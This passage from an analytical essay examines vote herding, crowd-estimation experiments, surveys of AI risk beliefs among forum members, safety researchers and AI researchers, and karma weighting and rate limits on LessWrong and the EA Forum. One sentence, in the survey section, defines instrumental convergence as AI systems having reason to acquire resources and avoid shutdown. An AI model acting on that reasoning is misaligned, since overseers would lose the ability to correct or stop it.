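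The published data cover 17 posts. The eight with an "Upvoted" comment scored 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62 and 120, an average of 44. The nine with a "Downvoted" comment scored 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33 and 45, an average of 20.8. If the comments caused the whole difference, a one-line comment from a stranger could double a post's karma.

Gwern checked the result with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. Matching every "Upvoted" post with every "Downvoted" one gives 72 pairs, and the "Upvoted" post has the higher score in 53 of them, counting each tie as half. If the comments made no difference, the expected number would be 36, and a result at least as lopsided as 53 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The post with 120 karma was by Yvain, one of the site's most popular writers. Without it, the "Upvoted" average falls to 33, the medians are almost the same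 (22 and 19), and the chance of such a result rises to 20%.

Gwern still reads the data as evidence of an effect, since with so few posts only an enormous effect could reach conventional significance. That is a fair point about the test, but the small sample is also a reason not to put much weight on the data. A 25% gain, as on the news site, would be about 5 points on an average of 21. Even if scores varied no more than those of the "Downvoted" posts did, an experimenter would need about 80 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain that size, so 17 posts can't distinguish a moderate effect from none.

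Another of Gwern's analyses gives a much stronger result, with a p-value of about two in a million even without Yvain's post. It treats karma as following a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and so assumes that every post attracts votes at the same underlying rate. But some posts are much more popular than others, and the variance among the remaining "Upvoted" posts is about 12 times the mean. The analysis therefore counts ordinary differences between posts as an effect of the comments.

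The treatment also differed from a planted vote because readers saw a comment with a reason attached and reacted to the comment itself. The "Downvoted" comments ended at about −6 karma on average, while the "Upvoted" ones stayed near zero. Some readers may have dismissed the criticism or never seen it, which would have weakened the treatment. The experiment is best read as weak evidence in the expected direction, and the case that forum votes herd rests mainly on the two much larger experiments on other sites.

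### Whether visible votes find better material

Herding in votes is harmful only if it promotes worse material. The music experiments measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, object that this assumes private votes are right. They chose to study teaching because the quality of an explanation can be measured without relying on votes, by whether people learn from it.

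The experiment used two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art, and 1,211 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For each course, ten workers answered questions and explained their answers. Groups of 25 others then voted for the explanations they found good. One group voted without seeing any totals, while three other groups saw running totals, with the most popular explanations at the top. About 100 new workers per group then read the group's top two explanations, took a test, and rated their own skill before and after the course.

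Workers who read explanations chosen by visible voting reported significantly more progress than those who read explanations chosen by private voting. They also reported more progress than workers who read the explanations the researchers had graded highest, although that difference is not significant under a stricter test for multiple comparisons. Test scores differed in the same direction, but the difference between visible and private voting was not significant. Outside professors rated the explanations chosen by visible and private voters about equally and preferred the researchers' choices to both.

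The result is evidence against the idea that visible votes always spoil a ranking, but it is weaker evidence that they improve one. Each course had a single group of private voters, so the answers of a hundred learners all depended on the choices of the same 25 people. Visible voting was also combined with sorting by popularity, which may have helped voters concentrate on a few promising explanations out of ten. A forum that publishes many posts a day is a harder case, because a good post that gets poor votes early may have few readers left to vote it back up.

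The split between the learners and the professors is relevant to forums too, because a reader who gives a post karma is reporting something close to "I learned from this". In these courses, that feeling did not always match expert grades or test scores. Readers of a post about extinction take no test that could check whether they learned from it.

### Numerical estimates

Platforms such as Metaculus collect numbers instead of votes, and experiments on numerical estimates can check them against a known answer. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in groups of 12, with each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, they saw no one else's answers for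 two of the questions, the group's average for two, and everyone's answers for the other two. They earned money for being close to the truth, not for agreeing with the group or beating anyone.

Students who saw other students' answers moved their own towards them, and the spread of estimates shrank sharply, but the group's error hardly changed. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so someone relying on that range would have been more likely to miss it. The students who saw others' answers nevertheless became more confident than those who worked alone.

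By the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance of the estimates falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error also falls. Copying therefore made students more accurate on average, although it did not make the group more accurate. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports the same benefit to individuals in groups of six. When participants could see one another's estimates, their median error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 in the first round to 9.8 in the third.

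*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) criticises Lorenz and colleagues' conclusion that influence does not improve accuracy, noting that it conflicts with earlier Delphi studies, in which feedback between rounds did improve accuracy. In the Zurich data, the groups' error did fall slightly, mostly among students who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues explain this in a footnote. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high. The true answer to the murder question was 198. The geometric mean of the first answers, which reduces the effect of extreme guesses, was 174, but the ordinary average was 838. Seeing an average that was much too high pulled students' low guesses upwards, closer to the truth. On questions that most people overestimate, the same feedback could have made the group less accurate.

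Whom people copy also matters. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, put people into online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then had two chances to revise. In the decentralised groups, everyone was equally connected and saw the average answer of four others. In the centralised groups, one person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer.

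The decentralised groups' average error fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers. It fell in 12 of the 13 groups, although in several of those the change was close to zero. The spread of estimates also narrowed, from 0.96 to 0.55. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that people whose first answers were better changed them less. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 100, 120, 140 and 160, an average of 130. If everyone moves halfway to the average, it stays at 130. If the person who is right doesn't move and the other three do, the average falls to about 126.

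The centralised groups' estimates depended heavily on the person at the centre. In the same example, suppose that person guessed 160. If the other three move halfway towards 160, and the central person moves halfway towards the average of the three, the group's average rises from 130 to 140. With the person who guessed 100 at the centre, it would fall to 120. According to *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, the centralised groups in the experiment were more likely to grow less accurate. A forum whose readers mostly follow a few prominent writers is more like a centralised group than a decentralised one.

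The gain in decentralised groups is not guaranteed either. When Becker ran a similar experiment on financial forecasts, the individual forecasts improved but the groups' averages hardly changed. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats centralisation as the main network property that determines whether a crowd is wise. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, disagree that centralisation is enough to determine this. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that a network's effect depends on how people's first estimates are spread around the truth. This fits the Zurich footnote, where feedback helped because the first guesses were skewed in a favourable direction.

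The experiment closest to a real forecasting platform took place on Estimize, where users predict companies' earnings before the companies announce them. Da and Huang (2020), cited in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), had the site hide other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average from users who could see other forecasts. Users who looked at more of the existing forecasts tended to be more accurate individually, but they put less weight on what they knew themselves, so less of that knowledge reached the average. This is the same pattern as in Zurich, but on questions that matter to the people answering them. Unlike most AI forecasts, earnings forecasts can be checked within weeks.

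### What carries over to AI risk

The researchers in Zurich could tell that their students had converged without improving because they knew the true number of murders. Nobody knows the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, so an observer of a forum can see estimates converge but can't check whether they have become more accurate. Convergence may look like progress even to the members, since the students grew more confident as their answers converged. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how members of a crowd with a shared initial bias move towards the most common answers and end up in close agreement on a value that may be far from the truth. If forum members started out unusually worried because of who joined, discussion would make their estimates look more reliable without removing that bias. The same would happen to a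 group that started out too relaxed.

Becker and colleagues' more hopeful result depends on accurate people sticking to their estimates. Someone who has counted the sweets carefully has good reason to do that, but people can be stubborn about AI risk without any such reason. Both camps in the 2022 forecasting tournament kept to their widely differing views, so stubbornness cannot have been a sign of accuracy on both sides.

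Incentives are likely to make copying worse on forums than in the laboratory. The Zurich students were anonymous to one another and gained nothing by agreeing, whereas forum members write under stable names and earn karma from people who will read their next post. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that people conform more, and groups decide worse, when rewards go to individuals. Automated accounts would not necessarily reduce herding, since *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) finds that people herd even when interacting with bots.

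But forums also differ from the experiments in a way that should slow a cascade. The experiments showed people bare numbers or vote totals, while forum members can read the reasoning behind a view and argue with it. The size of any herding effect on a forum is also uncertain, because the laboratory groups interacted for minutes and each planted signal was a single vote, while members of LessWrong have read one another for years. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to that kind of exposure.

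A platform could measure some of the herding among its users without waiting for an outcome. It could ask each new user for a probability of extinction, show the community's figure to a random half of them, and ask everyone again a week later. If the half who saw the figure moved towards it more than the others did, the difference would show how much of the community's agreement comes from seeing the number. It would not show which set of answers was more accurate.

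## Surveys of forum members, AI safety professionals and AI researchers

Most of what outsiders know about opinion in these communities comes from one-off surveys. Each team wrote its own question for its own list of people and couldn't control what respondents had read beforehand. Median estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from 5% to 50%. Some of that range is real disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from who received the question, how the team worded it and what respondents had recently been discussing.

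### Whom the surveys reached

*2022 Survey Results* reports that the organiser of the LessWrong census deliberately didn't advertise it outside the site that year and got 186 responses, 172 of them in the first week. In 2023 the same organiser also shared the link through Discord servers and a podcast, and the number of responses tripled to 558. The record is 3,083 in 2016, when people reposted the link on other sites that many users had moved to. The number of responses seems to follow publicity more closely than membership. In 2023, 43% of respondents had never published a post or a comment, and the median respondent had 20 karma, while a few prolific writers raised the mean to 935.

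Surveys of people who work on AI safety start from a list of names or organisations. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. Another team surveyed an overlapping set of organisations at about the same time and got 75 responses. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed its attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

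AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It had 352 respondents that year, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when it expanded from two publication venues to six and wrote to every author whose address it could find. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. At University College London, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a different kind of question in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They emailed 99,516 randomly selected AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 answers. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mainly about why they disagree. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has polled the general public, whose median estimate was about 15%.

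| Survey | Whom the organisers approached | Answers (response rate) | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2022 Survey Results* (LessWrong census) | Anyone who saw the link on LessWrong | 186 | Humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that kills over 90% of people | 70% | 59% |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | The same, plus other sites | 558 | The same | 65% | 58% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Researchers at MIRI, OpenAI and similar groups | 44 (38%) | The future is "drastically less" valuable because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
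| Second 2021 survey | An overlapping set of groups | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Invited attendees | 59 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% | 34% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | About 20,000 authors at six AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16% |
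| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 4,260 (4%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk | – |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | AI experts | 111 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed | – |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | About 180 people at the Harvard talk, before it began | 89 (49%) | As in the 2023 researcher survey, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% | 51% |
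| Rethink Priorities | General public | – | AI causes human extinction | About 15% | – |

Almost every pair of rows differs in more than one respect, so the difference between their medians doesn't isolate the effect of any one factor. A few pairs are similar enough to be informative.

### What the LessWrong census measures

The LessWrong figures look like the highest in the table and are the easiest to misread. The organiser labels the question "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", but respondents traditionally estimate the chance that humanity gets to 2100 without a catastrophe that kills nine-tenths of people. On that reading, the median respondent gave about a 30% chance of such a catastrophe in 2022 and 35% in 2023, from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. Neither census had a separate question about extinction from AI. A quarter of respondents in each year answered 30% or less,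 which implies at least a 70% chance of catastrophe. Some of them may be that pessimistic, but others may have gone by the label and given the chance of a catastrophe instead.

The census also gives a rough measure of the noise in a voluntary survey. In 2022 the organiser asked how likely it was that shape-shifting lizard people secretly control the world, and the mean answer was 0.3%. A year later the question was whether Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus. Two people were virtually certain of it, and the mean answer was 0.9%. The median was still zero, but if joke answers can raise the mean to 0.9%, the mean cannot distinguish a 0.38% risk of extinction, the superforecasters' figure, from a risk of zero.

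### Two surveys of similar people

The two surveys from 2021 come closest to a controlled comparison. The second team's definition was broader in one respect, because it counted deliberate misuse of AI as well as systems that don't do what their deployers intended. Its estimates should therefore have been higher, but its median was 10%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's survey.

Some of the gap between the two surveys comes from who replied. Of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, five worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Those five gave a mean answer of 80%. Without the MIRI staff and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's mean falls from 40% to 28%, not far from the other survey's 23%. But the median only falls to 26%, so a few very worried people can't explain the whole difference.

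The answer format may explain more of the difference. Bensinger let people write any number. The other team offered a list of options, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%, with the smallest first. Such a list makes small probabilities look like the normal answer. Bensinger's survey may have raised estimates, since it grew out of an online argument in which Bensinger had defended high ones. Respondents who had followed the argument knew what the sender believed, and Bensinger acknowledged that this might have anchored them or made them want to agree. To measure the effect of the format, an organiser could randomly give half of one sample the list and the other half a blank box. To measure the effect of the sender, two organisations with different reputations could send the same survey.

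In 2017, after discussing it with a researcher elsewhere, Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five named organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would drastically reduce the value of the future. Four years later, 11 of the 19 survey respondents who fitted the description (58%) answered more than 10% to the nearest equivalent question. The field may have changed in that time, and 19 people is a small group, but Bensinger seems to have overestimated how alarmed these close colleagues were, despite having talked to them for years. Outsiders who judge the field's opinion by its best-known members are likely to make larger errors.

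### The 2026 summit and its guest list

Answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. Respondents' comments show that they weren't all estimating the same event. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. The 25% median therefore combines answers based on several definitions, and is an upper limit on what the group would have said about extinction alone.

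The summit's organisers warned that the respondents were a self-selected group, most of whom had probably already concluded that the risks deserve attention. This selection also affects their views on timing. The median attendee gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, where AGI meant AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. In the 2023 survey of researchers, Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047. That is a harder test, and AI advanced quickly in the two years between the surveys, so selection doesn't explain the whole gap. But someone who expects AGI in 2070 has little reason to build a career around its dangers and is unlikely to be invited to a summit about them.

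When the results came out, a critic called the process an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by some of the people most central to those ideas, polled the guests, and reported the results as what leaders of the field believed. The complaint was mainly about priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on "AI-enabled human takeover", in which a small group uses AI to seize power, and several of the recommended memos had argued for more work on that problem. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

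The organisers conceded that an event about existential risk had selected people who take the subject seriously. Some talks and popular memos did emphasise human takeover, and some guests took the survey after reading the memos. But the organisers had soon stopped choosing which memos to highlight and ranked them by attendees' votes instead. Memos on risks from AI that does what its owners want got many votes, while some that the organisers had highlighted from the start got fewer. The organisers also thought many guests had probably answered the survey before opening the memos, though they didn't have full data.

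The reply deals better with the reading list than with the guest list. If the organisers know when each person answered, they could compare the answers given before the memos appeared with those given afterwards, and a large shift would support the critic. The votes are weaker evidence, because the same guests cast them and may have copied one another if they could see the running totals. Comparing dates can't show what people who weren't there would have said. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that the event might have missed, including MIRI's, the movement to pause AI development and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation.

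The same commenter thought averaging was the more serious problem. A summit includes a few people whose ideas shape the field and many who carry out or fund the work, and a median counts them all equally. The median is a fair way to find out what people in the field believe, but a poorer guide to the risk itself if many of them rely on the same three or four thinkers.

One finding suggests that the guests weren't simply repeating the memos. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into addressing misaligned AI, the danger most closely associated with the field. Guests who expected AGI after 2032 account for nearly all of this, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources. The critic's explanation was that the question was ambiguous. Some people may have wanted more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, where raising one item meant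 cutting another.

### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, the same as in the 2016 survey, and the 2023 survey found 5% again. A stable figure can still be wrong if the same kinds of people decline to take part each time.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 people invited to take the survey in 2023. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that he declined after reading the questions, because many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to be an existential danger. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher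 accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction with no explanation of how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. She suspects that those who reply are more junior, or keen to have their voices heard.

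Refusals like Dietterich's bias a survey, because sceptics who leave over the questions aren't counted. In an FAQ on the survey's methods, Grace argues that there can't be many like him. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see just the first three pages, the third of which mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Trying different logos on the invitation, including MIRI's, made no clear difference to response rates in 2022, though Grace admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.

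Grace's best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. People don't usually spend a quarter of an hour on a survey out of passion for a topic they have barely considered, so alarmed researchers can't be producing the median. The argument is convincing on that point, but it doesn't answer Dietterich, because the median will be too high if sceptics don't respond, even if none of the respondents are enthusiasts.

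The size of the overestimate depends on how many sceptics decline the survey. The 2024 round included a link where people who declined could say why. Only 12 did, and two of them feared consequences of such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. From this Grace estimates that something like 10% of non-respondents stayed away for such reasons, but doubts that the share is really so high. If that figure is right, if all these people would have answered below 5%, and if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then about 1,700 of the 20,000 people contacted are missing sceptics. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile. Grace reports that on the question about extinction or disempowerment this answer is 5%, the same as the respondents' median.

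The median is hard to shift because many respondents near the middle gave the same round number. The share of respondents above a threshold is less robust. In 2023, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and the treaty proposal quoted that 38%. Women replied at only about two-thirds of the average rate. If unworried researchers replied at two-thirds the rate of worried ones, the true share would be 29%. If worried researchers replied at two-thirds the rate of unworried ones, it would be 48%. By Meng's formula, more answers with the same response bias wouldn't narrow this range.

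Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, and that the exceptions would bias the results in different directions. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, so their low response rate slightly exaggerates extreme views, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely than average to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their low response rate would raise the overall estimate. Grace suggests that a future round could test for this bias better by paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ.

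Grace also has a good answer to the specific complaint about framing, but not to the general one. One type of question does assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, but another covers only the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The team randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of this second type, and the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, so the assumption Dietterich criticised doesn't produce the figure. However, the 10% came from the version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. A part can't be more likely than the whole, so the twofold difference comes from the wording or the random assignment. AI Impacts also notes that another team's similar question to researchers gave a median of 2%.

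Some people may type 5% when they mean something much smaller. The organisers of the 2022 tournament once asked a group for odds in the form "1 in X", after giving examples such as the chance of death by lightning, and got estimates of extinction nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that the effect has turned up only once, and that a person who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. That is reasonable on the evidence in the survey, but it is still unclear whether percentages or odds get closer to what people believed before they were asked, if they believed anything.

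### The 3% figure

In April 2026 *Nature* reported that only about 3% of AI researchers put extinction first among their worries. The figure comes from a University College London survey that O'Donovan and colleagues ran in June and July 2024. They object to surveys that treat researchers as forecasters, because a probability doesn't show how uncertain and varied their views are. They instead asked an open-ended question about what one thing worried people most, and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk was named by 3.4%, or about 126 people.

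The result doesn't contradict the 5% median, because the two surveys measured different things. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is certain to spread misinformation widely can reasonably name misinformation rather than extinction in one survey and give a 5% probability of extinction in the other. Neither answer shows how much effort the person thinks society should put into preventing extinction.

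The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, gives the full list in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, which is more than any single category but still a small minority. Karanam similarly combines the categories for harms from people using AI badly and gets nearly 25%. She acknowledges that the 3% is an incomplete measure, since a larger group worried about controlling future systems.

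Grace's FAQ makes the same criticism of non-response against the London team's survey. The London invitation offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the answers they analysed came from only about 4% of the people they invited. Counting only people who reached the end, the rate was about 5% for the London survey and 14% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The low rate doesn't show in which direction the London results are biased, if they are. An invitation from a university centre for responsible innovation might attract people who care about present harms, just as an invitation from AI Impacts might attract people who care about distant ones.

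### Which way the selection runs

Whether a group's estimate is biased upwards or downwards depends on the population it is compared with. The summit guests look alarmist compared with published AI researchers, but those researchers look relaxed compared with the general public, whose median in the Rethink Priorities poll was about three times as high. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% in a British government survey of the public. The gap could be explained by researchers' greater knowledge of AI or by their having chosen to spend their working lives on it.

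People who think AI is dangerous or pointless are less likely to go into it, so a survey of researchers will underrepresent them even if everyone invited responds. AI Impacts has similarly argued that people are more likely to enter AI if they expect it to advance quickly, so researchers as a group should predict human-level AI too early. That bias would affect risk estimates only indirectly. At the summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

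Selection can also happen within the profession. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that 33% of the AI practitioners it surveyed had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a similar survey by the Pew Research Center. Both surveys found experts more optimistic than the public, but the 23-point gap between the two groups of experts is larger than many of the differences from which commentators draw conclusions.

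The Harvard audience is the most extreme case. Its median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was ten times the researchers'. Soares, one of the paper's two authors, gave the talk, but the audience gave these answers before he spoke. Besides the condition about unimpeded development, the two surveys differed in format, since the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number. A second question, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, allows a cleaner comparison because other surveys used identical wording. Of the audience, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience and the undergraduates shared a university, so the gap of more than 50 points mostly reflects who chooses to go to such a talk, though the surveys were two years apart.

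Knowledge might justify some of this selection, if people who study the arguments become more worried because the arguments are good. Field found that only 21% of the 111 experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Field also found a link between familiarity and worry. This link was weaker in the AI Impacts survey, where researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. In the Harvard audience, people who knew the arguments well and people who hardly knew them started from similar estimates. But newcomers who weren't already worried had probably not attended, so this similarity isn't evidence that knowledge makes no difference.

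The oldest comparison shows how much an "expert" estimate can depend on who is recruited. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors, as expected from the AI Impacts argument. The average probability given to existential catastrophe as the long-run effect of such AI was 24% in the AGI group, 18% in the philosophy group, 8% among the most cited authors and 6% in the Greek association.

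The overall figure was 18%. The AGI group had a response rate of 65% and supplied 72 of the 170 answers. The Greek association was the largest group on the mailing list but had a response rate of 10%. Giving each group equal weight would lower the figure to 14%, and counting only the most cited authors would lower it to 8%.

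## Observation of forums: votes, standing and deference

Surveys record what members say when asked, but forums also produce evidence unprompted, because members vote on one another's writing every day. How well the highest-scoring posts represent the community depends on whose votes count most and who stays to vote.

### How votes add up

On both LessWrong and the EA Forum, a reader can click once for an ordinary vote or hold the button down for a strong one. According to *Vote Strength*, by the LessWrong developer jimrandomh (last edited in April 2024), an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma, and a strong vote is worth between 1 and 16. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* lists the same weights.

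| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Over most of the range, a strong vote gains about one point each time the voter's karma doubles. A post moves up the front page as its total score rises and down as it ages. Comments with low scores sink down the thread, and the software collapses those far enough below zero until a reader clicks on them.

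Suppose six ordinary readers vote a comment up, two vote it down, and two long-standing users with 5,000 karma each cast strong votes against it, which count 8 apiece. Leaving out the author's automatic vote, the total is 6 − 2 − 16 = −12, although 60% of the voters approved. If every vote counted once, the total would be +2. If the two long-standing users had cast ordinary votes, which count 2 apiece, it would be 0, so most of the gap comes from their choice to vote strongly. If the six supporters had 250 karma each and had also voted strongly, the total would have been +6. But people who merely like a comment have little reason to vote strongly for it unless they know it is about to disappear.

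No rule limits how many strong votes a person can cast. A user with 100 karma who always votes strongly has more influence than a user with 5,000 who always casts normal votes. Several high-karma members say they have used strong votes less as those votes gained weight, because most comments score between 0 and 10 and one vote of that size would outweigh everyone else's. A forum score therefore depends on how many people approved, how much karma they had and how freely they used strong votes, and an outsider can't tell how much each factor contributed.

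Strong votes are also less anonymous than they look. When a score suddenly drops by nine points, regular users can guess that a prominent member disapproved. That may influence later voters more than the single anonymous votes in the herding experiments did. Some LessWrong users say they roughly estimate the score a comment deserves and vote only if the current total is too high or too low, which works against herding. This corrects early errors but makes the score a poor measure of popularity, since readers who agree with the current score may not vote.

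### Quality and agreement

A single score does not distinguish a good argument from a popular conclusion. In 2022, LessWrong began letting readers cast two votes on each comment, one on whether they want to see more like it and one on whether they agree. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, people may value an argument whose conclusion they reject, or find an argument weak even though they share its conclusion. Agreement votes do not affect a comment's ranking or its author's karma. In the same month as LessWrong's change, david_reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting*, proposed the same system for the EA Forum, which later adopted it.

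Users disagreed about whether a separate agreement vote would work. One predicted that the karma and agreement totals would diverge only in unusual cases, such as excellent arguments for unpopular views, and offered to bet on it. Another pointed out that agreement votes give the author no karma, so anyone who wants to reward an ally still has a reason to use the karma vote. Researchers could measure the correlation between the totals, but a high correlation wouldn't prove that people confuse the two votes, because well-argued comments may also be right more often.

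The agreement score uses the same weights as karma, so it isn't an opinion poll either. In the first days, one comment showed an agreement score of −10 after a single vote. Readers can cast agreement votes only on comments. Posts, which outsiders are much more likely to read, still have a single score, and the forum can only ask people in its guide to judge them in the same spirit.

### Who gets to keep writing

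Karma also determines how often people can write. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023) lists the limits, as updated to January 2025. An account with less than 5 karma can make three comments a day and two posts a week. An account below zero can make one comment a day and one post every two weeks. If the comment in the example were a newcomer's first, its author would have −12 karma and be limited to one comment a day, although six of the ten voters liked it.

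The harsher limits apply only if several different people have voted a user down, so that one angry reader can't silence anyone. The safeguard's designer, a team member, has acknowledged that it works less well than intended. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even if most readers like their work, and one strong vote can then push them over the threshold. One user said they were limited because readers had voted down a correct technical claim out of ignorance. They cynically concluded that users should avoid stating facts that few readers already know, and should write comments that nobody will vote on, to push the bad scores out of the 20 most recent contributions that the software counts. The designer agreed that the system probably shouldn't have limited this user.

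Another member of the team thought that very few people were affected, but that estimate leaves out anyone who decided not to write. High standing also protects users, since those with at least 2,000 karma are exempt from one of the milder limits and can moderate the discussion under their own front-page posts.

Moderators also filter contributions, reviewing every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. LessWrong's guide sets particularly high standards for new users who come to write about AI. Moderators may reject a submission if it adds little and its author doesn't seem to have tried to understand the site's culture. One moderator explains in *What's with all the bans recently* (2024) that sincere effort isn't enough, since many who try still don't fit that culture.

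A site that attracts a lot of confused writing about AI has good reasons to screen submissions, but the people who discuss AI there have then been selected twice, first by choosing to come and then by established members choosing to let them stay. The second kind of selection is unusually easy to study because LessWrong displays rejected submissions on a public page without their authors' names. Researchers could mix these with accepted submissions and ask outside readers to rate each one for quality and for how much worry about AI it expresses. If moderators rejected sceptical submissions more often than worried ones of the same quality, the difference would show how strongly moderation favours worry.

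### The dispute over weighted votes

In *Poll*, Howard (April 2025) asked EA Forum users whether voting power should grow with karma. Howard worried that it leads to groupthink. People who hold the majority view earn more karma, which gives them stronger votes to reward others who agree. Dissenters lose visibility and voting power, and may stop writing.

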